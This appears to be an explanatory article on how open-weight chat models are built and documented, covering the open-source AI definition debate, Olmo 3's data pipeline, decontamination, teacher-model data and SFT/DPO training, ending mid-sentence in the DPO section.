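# Open-weight chat models: how they are trained and documented, and what this means for reproducible and safe research

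## What a developer releases when it releases a chat model

An open-weight chat model is a language model, tuned for conversation, that anyone can download, run on their own machines and alter. Kimi, Qwen, DeepSeek, Llama and OLMo are families of such models. The models behind ChatGPT and Claude are not open-weight, because OpenAI and Anthropic keep them on servers they control and sell access. Most developers of open-weight models publish only the files a user needs to run them. A few also publish the training text, the training code and copies of the model saved during training, which outsiders need to investigate why the model behaves as it does.

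### The parts of a chat model

A language model computes how probable each possible next token is, given some text. Tokens are common words, fragments of rarer words, and punctuation marks. A separate program, the tokenizer, cuts text into tokens and replaces each with a number from a fixed vocabulary. The model's output depends on these numbers and on its parameters (or weights), which are usually billions of numbers that developers set by training. The model is a function that returns p(xₜ₊₁ | x₁ … xₜ; θ), a probability for every token in the vocabulary, where x₁ … xₜ are the tokens so far and θ is all the parameters. To produce text, software picks one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the end and runs the function again.

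Training adjusts θ to raise the probabilities of the tokens that actually come next in a huge body of text (formally, it lowers the average of −log p). A model with only this training is a base model. Given only the question "How many legs does a spider have?", it may well continue with "How many legs does an ant have?", since lists of quiz questions are common on the web. Developers turn a base model into a chat model through post-training, which is further training on example dialogues and judgments of answers, until the likely continuation of a question is an answer to it.

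A chat model receives a dialogue as a single sequence of tokens, and the chat template determines how the dialogue is converted into that sequence. Suppose a company has set the instruction "Answer in one sentence" and a user then asks how many legs a spider has. Software stores these as a list of messages, each with a role and content, as in the usage example on the download page for a current model, Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3.1-Pro*. The template joins the messages into one sequence, with markers that open and close the system's turn and the user's turn, and ends it with a marker that opens the assistant's turn. The model continues the sequence with "A spider has eight legs." and a closing marker, at which point the software stops generation and displays the sentence. If the user asks a follow-up question, the software sends the whole sequence again with the new turn at the end. Templates differ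 between model families, and a chat model that receives a question with the wrong markers will usually still respond, but not necessarily as it did in its developer's tests.

A checkpoint is a saved copy of the parameters at one point in training. The published model is a checkpoint, normally the last of many, and developers usually keep the earlier ones private. The licence sets out what recipients may do with the files. Some developers use permissive software licences such as Apache 2.0 or MIT. Others write their own. Meta's licence for Llama 2 prohibits certain uses and requires the very largest companies to ask permission, and Kimi K3.1 Pro also has a custom licence.

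### Three levels of access

| What an outsider can do | Hosted service | Open weights | Fully open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Query the model | Yes, on the provider's terms | Yes | Yes |
| Run a fixed copy | No | Yes | Yes, often at earlier stages of training too |
| Modify it | Only through tuning that the provider offers | Yes | Yes, from any published checkpoint |
| Inspect the internals | No | Yes, as they are in the finished model | Yes, and often how they developed |
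| Retrain it from the start | No | No | Yes, given enough computing power |

The second row matters most for anyone who wants to repeat an experiment. The provider of a hosted service can update the model, change its hidden instructions or retire it, so a researcher who queried it in March may not be able to query the same model in September. A researcher who downloads the model can keep using the same version. They can also record its activations (the intermediate numbers the model computes while processing a sentence), change them and watch the effect, or train the model further.

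The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus argues in *Open-source is NOT the same as open-weight* that outsiders with only the weights cannot investigate a model nearly as well as its makers can. The Open Source Initiative, the non-profit that maintains the definition of open source software, gives a valid reason: without the training code or intermediate checkpoints, outsiders cannot work out when a bias entered the model. They can still measure a bias in the finished model and often reduce it by further training, so the organisation overstates the problem when it adds that errors become nearly impossible to rectify.

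People may also have permission to run a model but lack the hardware. Kimi K3.1 Pro has 2.8 trillion parameters, which take up about 5.6 terabytes at two bytes each, or about 1.4 terabytes when compressed to four bits each, far more than a single consumer graphics card can hold (问舟, 2026, *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重*). Most people can use a model of that size only through a hosting service, though they can choose among hosts.

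### The dispute over "open source"

In October 2024 the Open Source Initiative published version 1.0 of its Open Source AI Definition. An AI system qualifies if its terms let anyone use it for any purpose without asking, study how it works, modify it, and share it with or without changes. To exercise those freedoms people need the system in the form that suits modification best. For ordinary software that form is the source code. For machine learning, the definition lists three things:

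- the parameters;
- the complete code for processing the data and for training and running the system;
- "data information", which means enough detail about the training data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system.

Intermediate checkpoints are optional, and so is some of the training data. The Open Source Initiative's *Answers to Frequently Asked Questions* divides data into four classes. Developers must share data that they can legally reshare. They must say where to get data that is public on the web but not theirs to pass on, and data that others can obtain or buy. They need only describe data that nobody may share, such as patient records, but in enough detail that a hospital could assemble a dataset with the same structure from its own patients. A model trained partly on such records can therefore be open source AI by the Initiative's definition without being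 fully open, which means released with its training data and code.

In *AI Industry is Trying to Subvert the Definition of “Open Source AI”*, the security researcher Bruce Schneier (2024) argues that a definition of open source AI makes no sense if it lets developers withhold training data. A neural network gets its program from that data, he argues, so the data is its source code. The Open Source Initiative replies that a programmer can read the source code of the Linux kernel, edit a line and reliably rebuild the program, whereas even a model's creators struggle to repeat the training that produced its behaviour. People who adapt trained models generally do not go back to the data. The law also often permits training on data but not sharing it, so a strict rule would confine open source AI to the niche of models that can be trained on open data alone.

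Some developers go further than the Open Source Initiative. They argue that since people modify a model by starting from its weights, the weights and some fine-tuning code are already the preferred form for modifying it, so any model released this way under an approved licence is open source. Their opponents compare the weights to a compiled program, which does not become open source just because it was expensive to compile.

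Much of this depends on what "modify" covers. The weights are enough to change a finished model's tone or teach it a new task, and hardly anyone would retrain from scratch to do either. But a researcher who wants to find out what happens without a particular source in the training data needs the data or a usable substitute. Those who favor looser requirements have more trouble dismissing the freedom to study, since nobody can check what a model learned from if its training data is undisclosed. The legal argument for the exemption is strong. The argument that training is unpredictable is weaker, because the results can depend on the data even when training is hard to repeat.

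Volunteers tested the Open Source Initiative's definition of open source AI on existing models. Pythia, OLMo, Amber, CrystalCoder and T5 passed. BLOOM, StarCoder2 and Falcon would probably have passed with different legal terms. Llama 2, Grok, Phi-2 and Mixtral failed because of missing components, restrictive terms or both, although companies and newspapers have often called models of this sort open source. The Open Source Initiative does not treat these results as certifications. The policy institute Open Future's *The Open Source AI Definition is a step forward* (2024) praised the definition mainly for being clear about what open source AI is not, but still considered data sharing unsettled. The Linux Foundation's Model Openness Framework instead grades openness in three tiers, according to Kluwer Copyright Blog's *Open Source Artificial Intelligence Definition 1.0* (2025).

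Developers have adopted open licences faster than they have disclosed their data and training code. *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness*, from the Open Source Initiative (OSI), reports that half of the ten most used models in a 2026 Mozilla survey carry an OSI-approved licence, but adds that such a licence alone does not satisfy the OSI's definition of open-source AI. "Open-weight" is the safer term for a model released without its data and training code.

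### From borrowed answers to trillion-parameter releases

The first popular open chat models were trained on the outputs of OpenAI's models. In February 2023 Meta gave researchers access to LLaMA, a family of base models. Within weeks, a Stanford group made Alpaca by training the smallest LLaMA model on about 52,000 instructions and answers generated with an OpenAI model. Vicuna followed, trained on about 70,000 conversations that ChatGPT users had shared online. This method was cheap (Alpaca cost under $600 to make), but the resulting models picked up the style of OpenAI's models more readily than their knowledge, and OpenAI's terms forbade using its outputs to build competing models.

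For Llama 2-Chat, released in July 2023, Meta did the post-training itself, using human-written answers and more than a million human comparisons between answers. It published the weights and a long description of the method, but not the data. The model performed well below the best hosted models. SemiAnalysis' *Are Open Models Catching Up* gives the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 a score of 39.9 and OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo 75.7 on a composite of four benchmarks, where 100 is the best result of each era. It took a year for an open-weight model, Llama 3.1 405B, to close that gap. In December 2024, the Chinese company DeepSeek released V3, which scored within 1.5 points of OpenAI's GPT-4o on the same kind of composite.

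During the same period, research groups with much smaller budgets made fully open releases. EleutherAI's Pythia (2023) was a set of base models in a range of sizes, released with the data and checkpoints from throughout training so that researchers could study how models learn. LLM360 released Amber at the end of that year. The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) followed with OLMo in early 2024, and released chat versions along with the base model's data and code.

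### The position in late 2026

The strongest open-weight model is Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Moonshot cut hacking material from the training data before announcing the model on 23 October 2026 and publishing the weights on 4 November, according to Constantin's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026). It is a mixture-of-experts model, meaning that only part of the network works on any one token. About 104 billion of its 2.8 trillion parameters are active at a time, according to TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026). Moonshot made it by giving an earlier model, Kimi K3, much more post-training.

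The gap between open-weight and closed models depends on the benchmark. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* reports that the model scores 65.7% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of coding agents, against 66.4% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and 58.2% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Developers choose which tests to advertise, so broader indexes are a better guide. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) uses a composite index to find when a publicly available closed model first reached each open model's score. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out and 93 days behind on 3 December. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. These figures exclude unreleased closed models. Using its own index, Epoch AI finds an average lag of four months since January 2026.

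Public benchmarks may overstate how well open models perform. Across 17 benchmarks, the LessWrong analysis *How far behind are open models?* found that open models trailed closed models by 4 to 6 months on tests with public questions and by 8 to 10 months on private tests. Its data are older than Raschka's, so these figures do not apply directly, but the larger gap on private tests is a reason to treat three months as a low estimate.

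Chinese developers also lead in use. Lambert and Brand (2026), in *The ATOM Report*, tracked about 1,500 language models on Hugging Face, the website where most developers publish open models, and counted downloads since November 2023 by the location of the developer's headquarters:

| Developer's region | Downloads to March 2025 | Downloads to March 2026 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | 97 million | 1.15 billion | 11.9 times |
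| United States | 177 million | 723 million | 4.1 times |
| Europe | 65 million | 163 million | 2.5 times |

China passed the United States in downloads in the summer of 2025. Most of its total comes from a single family, Alibaba's Qwen, with 942 million downloads, and 69% of the new derived models in February 2026 were based on Qwen. Downloads are a poor measure of how many people use a model, though, because automated test systems fetch the same small model repeatedly, while a company that copies a model once and serves it to millions counts once. Longpre, Akiki and colleagues (2025), in *Economies of Open Intelligence*, corrected for some of this by counting one download per user per day, and also included image and speech models. Among models less than a year old in August 2025, they still found China narrowly ahead, with 17.1% of downloads to the United States' 15.8%. By August 2026,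 China's share of all Hugging Face downloads was 41%, according to Stan (2026), in *Hugging Face CEO*.

People mostly download smaller models than the ones that top the indexes. About three quarters of the downloads that Lambert and Brand tracked went to models with fewer than 10 billion parameters. Most of the American open models above 100 billion parameters released in the first seven months of 2026 were adaptations or conversions of Chinese ones, according to a Hugging Face report described in 华尔街见闻's *过去7个月，美国开源模型向中国“抄作业”*. NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 and Thinking Machines Lab's Inkling were among the few original models.

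Few developers release everything, and their models are smaller. Ai2 remains the most prolific of them. On 30 November 2026 it released Olmicro, five models of 275 million to 2.7 billion parameters that share one architecture and training recipe. The release includes code, logs and checkpoints from throughout training, so researchers can start from any checkpoint and try something different. Apertus, from the Swiss universities ETH Zurich and EPFL and the national supercomputing centre, comes in sizes of 8 and 70 billion parameters under an Apache licence, and reached version 1.5 in July 2026. Marin, a project that began at Stanford, runs its experiments in public, including the ones that fail.

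NVIDIA releases more than other large companies. For Nemotron 3, it committed to publishing the weights, the training software and recipes, and all the data it has the right to redistribute. Outsiders cannot get the rest of the data. The testing firm Artificial Analysis gives the Nemotron 3 family 83% on its openness index and most leading Chinese models less than 50%.

Downloads have shifted away from models with documented training data. Longpre and colleagues found that models with disclosed, available training data accounted for 79.3% of downloads in 2022 and 39% in 2025. Part of that fall reflects a change in the kind of model people download, since the most popular models in 2022 were small ones for classifying and searching text, not chat models. But 2025 was also the first year in which models without such disclosure were downloaded more than those that met the Open Source Initiative's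 definition.

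## Assembling the training data

A chat model learns from several datasets in turn. The first contains trillions of tokens, mostly from web pages, and the last may contain only a hundred thousand questions. Olmo 3, a family of models that Ai2 released in November 2025, is a good example to follow because Ai2 published the data for every stage. It has base models of 7 and 32 billion parameters and two main kinds of chat model: Think, which writes out long reasoning before it answers, and Instruct, which answers directly. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Olmo 3*, describe six stages:

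| Stage | Amount of data | Contents |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | Up to 5.9 trillion tokens | Web pages, scientific PDFs, code |
| Midtraining | 100 billion tokens | The best web text, plus maths, code, questions and worked reasoning |
| Long-context extension | 50 billion tokens (7B) or 100 billion (32B) | Long PDFs and more midtraining data |
| SFT | About 2.3 million examples (Think), 2.2 million (Instruct) | Prompts with answers to imitate |
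| DPO | Up to 200,000 pairs (Think), 260,000 (Instruct) | Prompts with a better and a worse answer |
| RLVR | 104,869 prompts (Think), 171,950 (Instruct) | Prompts with a way to grade the answer |

The first three stages produce the base model and use more than 90% of the computing power.

### From pool to mixture

A data pool is all the text a developer has collected and cleaned for a stage. The data mixture is what the model actually trains on, and it leaves out some of the pool and repeats other parts. Ai2 published both. For pretraining they compare as follows:

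| Source | Tokens in pool | Tokens in mixture | Share of mixture | Mixture ÷ pool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web pages | 8.14 trillion | 4.51 trillion | 76.1% | 0.55 |
| Scientific PDFs | 972 billion | 805 billion | 13.6% | 0.83 |
| Code from GitHub | 137 billion | 409 billion | 6.9% | 3.0 |
| Mathematical web pages | 34 billion | 152 billion | 2.6% | 4.5 |
| Papers in LaTeX | 21 billion | 51 billion | 0.9% | 2.4 |
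| Wikipedia and Wikibooks | 3.7 billion | 2.5 billion | 0.04% | 0.7 |

The model was trained on the mathematical pages four or five times on average, but never on about two thirds of the web documents in the pool. Outsiders who have only a pool therefore cannot tell what a model was trained on.

Most of the pool comes from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web. The team took 104 snapshots from 2013 to the end of 2024, containing 252.6 billion documents, and used simple rules to discard about 85% of the documents. The rules removed spam and adult sites, very short or very long pages, pages full of symbols or repeated text, and pages that a language detector did not recognise as English. The whole step cost about $11,300 in rented computing.

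The remaining 38.7 billion documents were full of copies, because Common Crawl visits the same sites again and again and sites copy one another. The team removed copies in three passes:

1. **Exact copies.** Software computes a short fingerprint of each document's text and keeps one document per fingerprint. This left 12.8 billion documents.
2. **Near-copies**, such as the same article under two different headers. This left 9.8 billion.
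3. **Repeated passages**, such as menus and footers. The team searched for strings of at least 500 bytes that occur more than once, and cut 14% of the remaining text.

The second pass is harder because comparing 12.8 billion documents pair by pair is infeasible. The team used MinHash, which treats each document as the set of its five-token sequences. The similarity of two documents with sets A and B is J = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|, the share of their combined sequences that appear in both. If a hash function puts all possible sequences in a random order, the chance that two documents have the same first sequence is J. The team used 26 groups of 11 such hashes and flagged any two documents that matched on every hash in at least one group. The probability of flagging a pair is 1 − (1 − J¹¹)²⁶, which is about 90% when J = 0.8 and 1% when J = 0.5. The team then checked the flagged documents more strictly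 and kept the most recent copy.

They ran this deduplication pass separately on 32 portions of the data. If documents are assigned to portions at random, a page and its only near-copy will usually be in different portions, and both will be kept. The method mainly reduces the number of copies of pages that exist in many versions.

Next, the team used a small classifier to score each page for quality. They had trained it to distinguish ordinary web pages from chatbot conversations, instructions with answers, and explanations from the Reddit forum "Explain Like I'm Five". Pages score higher if they resemble helpful answers to questions, so the selection of pretraining text already favours the style of a chat model.

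To decide how much of each topic and source to use, the team trained many 30-million-parameter models on different random mixtures and scored them on a range of tasks. For each task they fitted a formula that predicts the score from the mixture, then searched for the mixture with the best predicted average, without repeating any source more than about four to seven times. In a trial on a larger model, the chosen mixture of web topics did worse than the natural proportions on only 13 of 54 tasks. But the method optimises only for the tasks selected for scoring. The final mixture leans heavily towards science and software, and Ettinger and colleagues attribute a slight drop in general knowledge since OLMo 2 to that emphasis.

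Finally, the team dropped the worst 40% of web pages in each topic and repeated the best ones up to seven times (upsampling). These repeats were chosen for quality, unlike the copies removed earlier, which were mostly of whatever the web happens to duplicate. In trials with 1-billion-parameter models, upsampling beat keeping only the top 50%, 30%, 10% or 5% of pages. On maths, models trained on the upsampled data needed 0.74 bits to encode each byte of the correct answer, compared with 0.84 for the best of the simple cut-offs (lower is better).

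### Midtraining and long documents

About a third of the midtraining mixture is high-quality web pages and PDFs. The rest is code (20%), maths (19%), questions and answers (14%), worked reasoning (8%) and instructions with answers (6%). About 58% of the mixture is synthetic, mostly text that a language model wrote or rewrote. For instance, GPT-4o mini turned Reddit threads into billions of tokens of multiple-choice questions.

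The team tested each candidate dataset by training briefly on 5 billion tokens of it and 5 billion tokens of web text, then comparing the result with that of training on 10 billion tokens of web text alone. Many datasets raised some scores and lowered others. The Reddit questions raised the score on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam of general knowledge, from 55.6 to 58.8 but lowered a maths score from 6.1 to 4.5. In a full-length run, training on a mixture without maths, code or reasoning data gave a maths score of 27.5, compared with 57.3 for the final mixture, and almost no improvement on other questions.

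The formatting of training data also matters. When the team included a chat template's special tokens in the midtraining data, the base model began to produce those tokens in its answers. Its score on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, fell from 49.4 to 0, mainly because the scoring software could no longer extract the answers. The team left the tokens out until SFT.

Long-context extension raises the length of text the model can handle from 8,192 to 65,536 tokens. Long scientific PDFs make up 34% of the training data for this stage, some of them with added exercises such as counting how often a word occurs. The other 66% is shorter midtraining text, which limits how much the model worsens at ordinary tasks. In an early trial with the proportions reversed, scores on those tasks fell by 2.5 points instead of 0.8.

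### Keeping test questions out

Benchmark questions appear on the web and in public datasets, so a model may train on the questions that researchers later use to test it. Decontamination means removing such questions from the training data.

Ai2's tool for this, decon, looks for n-grams (runs of n consecutive tokens) that also occur in a benchmark. It samples each training document at regular intervals. When it finds a match, it checks the text on both sides until too many n-grams fail to match, and then computes the overlap:

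O = Σ idf(n-grams shared with the test question) / Σ idf(all n-grams in the test question)

The idf weight is larger for rarer n-grams, so a match on a common phrase such as "which of the following" adds little to the score. If the benchmark includes answers, the question normally contributes 75% of the final score and the answer 25%. The team deleted documents that scored above a threshold. For the post-training data, they used a simpler rule and removed any example that contained at least half of a test question's 8-grams.

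Public datasets contained entire validation or test sets. Flan, a popular collection of instructions built from older benchmarks, was among the most contaminated. To measure the effect, the team trained on the midtraining mixture with and without decontamination. Scores on DROP and SQuAD, two tests of reading comprehension, were noticeably lower with decontamination. Some of that drop may come from losing legitimate training data, because the team also removed the benchmarks' training questions, including more than 60,000 from DROP. GSM8K had leaked completely, yet the model did better on it with decontamination, possibly because the leaked copies had a different format from the test.

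A claim that data is decontaminated is only as reliable as the tool used. The first version of decon missed SQuAD because of a processing error. The team also concentrated on midtraining and later stages, reasoning that models memorise most near the end of training. Test questions may therefore remain in the pretraining data. Matching n-grams will also generally miss paraphrased or translated questions.

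It also does not stop developers from training for a particular test. Ai2 generated 100 similar problems for each of the 7,500 training problems in the MATH benchmark, and in a small trial this raised the MATH score by 13.2 points. This is legitimate, but it makes a high MATH score weaker evidence of general mathematical ability.

### Where the conversations come from

Developers get conversation data from people who write examples, from logs of real chats, and from other models.

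Volunteers wrote the conversations in OpenAssistant, which supplies only 6,800 of the 2.27 million SFT examples for the 7B Think model. DeepSeek R1 generated new answers even for these examples, because the volunteers' answers lack the long reasoning that Think is trained to imitate.

The main set of logged chats is WildChat, whose creators offered free access to OpenAI's models in return for permission to publish the conversations. It supplies 302,406 prompts for Instruct's SFT. What people really ask for is not always what a developer wants to train on. In one set of 57,819 samples, the team counted about 4,600 appearances by Natsuki, Monika, Sayori and Yuri, four characters from the same video game. They limited each character to ten appearances. They also discarded about half of a new batch of 75,000 WildChat conversations.

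Other models wrote most of the answers:

| Olmo 3 dataset | Teachers |
|---|---|
| Midtraining | GPT-4.1 and o4-mini (new reasoning), GPT-4o mini and Qwen2.5 (questions), Qwen3 (rewritten maths) |
| Long-context extension | OLMo 2 32B (exercises added to PDFs) |
| Think SFT | QwQ-32B (maths, science, code, precise instructions), DeepSeek R1 (chat, safety, other languages) |
| Instruct SFT | GPT-4.1 (replacing older GPT answers), GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 (tool use) |
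| Think DPO | Qwen3 32B (better answers), Qwen3 0.6B (worse answers) |
| Instruct DPO | The same two Qwen models, plus answers from about 20 models with GPT-4.1 as judge, and some from GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 |

The DPO sets include bad answers on purpose. When the team trained a development model to imitate Qwen3 32B's answers, its average score fell from 70.3 to 64.5, apparently because it had already learned from better examples. When they instead trained it to prefer those same answers to ones from the much smaller Qwen3 0.6B, its score rose to 72.9. The improvement depended on the difference in quality between the two answers. The team's first attempt at a newer Instruct set failed, probably because all the models writing answers were too good.

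Training data generated by a teacher model carries traces of that model. The Olmo team removed answers that named other developers or gave a training cut-off date, reasoning in which at least 5% of the characters were Chinese, and reasoning that reflected Chinese political values. They also added 290 examples about Olmo's own identity. Such filters catch only what someone thought to look for, so a teacher model's subtler traits can remain in the data.

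### Prompts for reinforcement learning

The RLVR sets contain no answers to imitate. The model writes its own, and software grades them.

| Domain | Source | Think | Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precise instructions | IF-RLVR | 30,186 | 38,000 |
| Maths | OMEGA | 15,000 | 20,000 |
| | AceReason-Math | 6,602 | – |
| | Open-Reasoner-Zero | 3,000 | 14,000 |
| | KlearReasoner-MathSub | 3,000 | 9,000 |
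| | DAPO-Math | 2,584 | 7,000 |
| | Polaris | – | 14,000 |
| Code | AceCoder | 9,767 | 20,000 |
| | KlearReasoner-Code | 8,040 | – |
| | SYNTHETIC-2 | 3,000 | – |
| | Nemotron Post-training Code | 2,303 | – |
| General chat | Tülu 3 | 7,129 | 18,955 |
| | WildChat-4.8M | 7,129 | 18,761 |
| | Multi-Subject RLVR | 7,129 | 12,234 |
| **Total** | | **104,869** | **171,950** |

Maths problems come with the correct answer and coding problems with tests to run. Precise instructions contain requirements that a program can check, such as a word limit. General chat prompts have no such check, so another model, Qwen3 32B, scores each answer, and these prompts are "verifiable" only in a loose sense. They make up 20% of the Think prompts and 29% of the Instruct prompts.

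A model learns nothing from a prompt it always gets right. For the 7B Think model, the team generated eight answers to each prompt and dropped prompts the model got right more than five times. They skipped this step for the Instruct model and chose easier maths and coding problems, because they wanted it to follow everyday instructions rather than solve hard problems.

More training on the same prompts can still help a lot. In an update to its *Olmo 3* release announcement, Ai2 says it trained the 32B Think model on this set for another 21 days. The model's score on IFBench, a test of precise instruction following, rose by more than 20 points.

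### Adding one source at a time

To choose the SFT mixtures, Ettinger and colleagues started from a base set of 100,000 examples, added up to 100,000 from one source, and trained a version of OLMo 2 on the result. They did this once with reasoning data for Think and once with ordinary answers for Instruct. The table gives the change in score, in points, compared with the base set alone:

| Source added | Test | Average | Following instructions (IFEval) | Chat (AlpacaEval) | Code (HumanEval) |
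|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Precise instructions | Think | +6.7 | +34.7 | +15.2 | −10.4 |
| | Instruct | +1.7 | +12.4 | −0.3 | −8.6 |
| User chats | Think | +5.0 | +13.1 | +19.5 | −6.7 |
| | Instruct | +1.9 | −2.0 | +13.4 | 0.0 |
| Safety | Think | +1.7 | +5.2 | +14.0 | −3.7 |
| | Instruct | −2.0 | −5.7 | +1.0 | −9.2 |

Instruction data made the models much better at following instructions, and user chats made them much better at chat. These effects are large and appear in both tests, so they are probably real.

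The drops in score are harder to interpret. HumanEval has only 164 problems, so the 9.2-point drop from adding safety data to Instruct amounts to 15 problems. The standard error of a difference between two such scores is about 4 points, so that drop is suggestive, but the 3.7-point drop for Think is not evidence of a real decline. Most of the drops also have a simpler explanation, which is that adding 100,000 examples without code halves the share of code in the set. Several other sources lowered the coding score too.

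The safety data lowered the average score for Instruct but raised it for Think. Neither test measured safety, so the lower Instruct score is not enough to judge whether the safety data was worth including.

Results from small tests also may not carry over to the final model. The OLMo 2 model in the Instruct test solved 6.6% of MATH problems, while the 7B Olmo 3 Instruct solved 65.1% after SFT, and data that helps a weak model may do nothing for a strong one. Adding sources one at a time also can't show how they interact. Later tests on preference pairs had results that were not predictable from the table. Removing safety prompts lowered HumanEval from 68.5 to 51.0, and filling half the set with extra coding prompts lowered it to 51.7. Tests like these can show whether a source has a big effect on the skill it targets, but they can't determine the best share for each source. The team made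 only modest use of the SFT tests, keeping at least some of every source because nearly all of them helped with something.

### What other developers disclose

The chip maker AMD has also made a fully open model, the 3-billion-parameter Instella (Liu, Wu and colleagues, *Instella*, 2025), built largely from other people's published data. The team pretrained it on 4.07 trillion tokens from two existing collections, one of them Ai2's Dolma. They then trained it on about 58 billion tokens that include Ai2's midtraining data for OLMo 2, and also took their preference pairs from OLMo 2. Their own contribution was 28.5 million tokens of maths. To make this data, they used Qwen2.5-72B to turn GSM8K training problems into small programs, then changed the numbers and ran the programs to get new answers. This makes wrong answers much less likely than asking a model to solve each new problem.

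Reusing data lets a small team build a documented model without crawling the web. But it also makes OLMo and Instella less independent, since a flaw in Dolma could affect both. Finding the same behaviour in both models is therefore weaker evidence than finding it in two models trained on separate data.

Developers that release only weights often say how much data they used but say much less about what was in it. Ettinger and colleagues list how many tokens developers used for long-context extension. Among the weights-only models, Moonshot used 400 billion for Kimi K2, Meta 800 billion for Llama 3.1 and DeepSeek 840 billion for V3.1. The fully open Apertus used 225 billion and SmolLM3 100 billion. These figures help someone planning a training run, but they do not show which documents a model was trained on. Liu and colleagues complain that the data for models such as Llama, Qwen and Gemma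 remains undisclosed or proprietary, so outsiders cannot properly check it for contamination. Outsiders also cannot check a developer's claim to have removed something from the data.

### Consent, copyright and licences

Ai2's crawler for scientific PDFs identified itself, did not bypass paywalls and obeyed robots.txt, the file in which a website lists the pages that crawlers should avoid. These practices respect the wishes of whoever runs the site, who often did not write its content. People who posted on the web in 2013 could hardly have agreed to let their posts be used to train chat models that did not yet exist.

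Much of the text is also under copyright, even if anyone can read it for free. A developer that publishes its data takes a further legal risk, because it distributes copies as well as training on them. It is also easier to sue than a developer that keeps its data secret, because authors can search a published dataset, such as Ai2's, for their own work.

Personal information needs different rules for different types of document. An author's name and employer belong in a published paper, but the same details in a bank statement do not belong in training data. Ai2 therefore asked whether each type of document was meant for the public, and used Google's Gemma 3 models to sort the PDFs, which removed 4.9% of them. Removing personal data before training is important because it is hard to do afterwards. Hohensinner, Mutlu and colleagues (2026) note in *Tracing the Data Trail* that there is no general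 way to erase a person's data from a finished model, although European law gives people a right to be forgotten.

When collecting chats, Ai2 excluded prompts from ShareGPT, a site where people posted their ChatGPT conversations, because their provenance was questionable. WildChat's users agreed to have their conversations used in training, but posting a conversation on ShareGPT for others to read did not imply that consent.

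Licences can also restrict training on another model's outputs. Meta's Llama licence requires any model trained on Llama's outputs to have "Llama" in its name. Some of the best public maths and code datasets contain text that Llama had rewritten, so Ai2 made its own versions with Qwen models. The maths replacement worked at least as well as the original, raising the MATH score by 18.5 points compared with the original's 16.0, though it used more tokens. With the same amount of data, the code replacement raised HumanEval by 5.0 points compared with the original's 10.3, and it needed more data to catch up.

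Ai2 did not replace the GPT outputs in the same way, although OpenAI bans using them to build competing models. Terms of service are a contract with the customer, and it is less clear whether they bind someone who only downloads a dataset that a customer made. Anyone who plans to sell a derived model should check the terms of service for every teacher model as well as the dataset's licence.

Even a fully open model has undisclosed sources if its teacher models were trained on undisclosed data. Hohensinner and colleagues warn that a teacher can pass on its biases, or proprietary text accidentally included in its training data, and that not knowing the teacher's data adds a second layer of uncertainty. Ai2 advertises "full traceability back to training data", and for Olmo 3 a researcher can find the example that taught the model a particular phrase. But if DeepSeek R1 or GPT-4.1 wrote that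 example, the researcher cannot trace it any further, because neither DeepSeek nor OpenAI has published its model's training data.

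## Tuning the model for conversation

A base model is not trained to stop once it has answered a question. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) gives an example from Llama 3.1 405B Base. Given "The president of the united states in 2006 was", the model correctly continues with George W. Bush, then moves on to the governor of Florida, an executive order and the rights of plant breeders.

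Post-training tunes the model for conversation, and most open recipes now do it in three stages. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the model to imitate good answers. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains it to prefer better answers to worse ones. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), the model writes its own answers, and training reinforces the ones that pass a check.

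### SFT: imitating answers

An SFT example is a finished conversation. Software puts it into the chat template, and the model computes a probability for each token, as in pretraining, but only the assistant's tokens count towards the loss:

L = − Σ mₜ log p(xₜ | x₁ … xₜ₋₁; θ) / Σ mₜ

The mask mₜ is 1 for tokens the assistant should produce and 0 for all others. In the spider conversation, the user's question has a mask of 0, while "A spider has eight legs." and the closing marker have a mask of 1. The question still affects the result because each prediction depends on the tokens before it, but the model isn't trained to write questions. The closing marker is included because the model has to learn when to stop. An included token adds 0.11 to the sum if the model gives it a probability of 0.9, and 0.69 if the probability is 0.5.

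The formula gives every assistant token the same weight, but software doesn't always. GPUs process a large batch in pieces. If the software averages the loss within each piece and then averages the pieces, a token in a piece with 100 assistant tokens has 100 times the weight of a token in a piece with 10,000. Summing the token losses avoids this. *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (2026), which repeats OLMo 2's post-training, notes that Ai2's logged SFT run for the 1-billion-parameter model summed the losses, but the published code averages them by default. Anyone who uses the default settings therefore trains with a slightly different loss.

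For Olmo 3, the team moved supervised fine-tuning (SFT) to their pretraining software, adding masks and packing several conversations into each sequence. They trained for two passes over the data and tried several learning rates, which control the size of each adjustment to the parameters. The final 32B Think checkpoint from this stage is a weighted average of the parameters from two runs with different learning rates.

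The Instruct model starts from the Think model's SFT checkpoint rather than from the base model. In a test on an intermediate 7B version, this raised the average score on ten benchmarks from 44.5 to 47.8. The answers stayed short and contained no leftover reasoning. Training on long worked solutions evidently helps even when the model answers directly, though the benefit may come simply from more training on maths and code.

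SFT also teaches Instruct to use tools. In these examples, the system's turn describes the available functions, the assistant's turns contain function calls, and the results appear in turns with a separate "environment" role. Ettinger and colleagues found that using one format for all tools was crucial. The finished 7B Instruct model answers 24.4% of a set of questions about scientific papers from memory and 38.2% when it can search the papers. Qwen 2.5 7B drops from 36.0% to 29.8% with the same tools. The set has only 75 questions, so Olmo's gain amounts to about ten questions.

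### DPO: preferring one answer to another

SFT only shows the model answers to copy. DPO also shows it answers to avoid. Each training example has a prompt x, a preferred answer y⁺ and a rejected answer y⁻. The team keeps a frozen copy of the SFT model as a reference, with parameters θ₀, and measures how far the model in training has moved from it on each answer:

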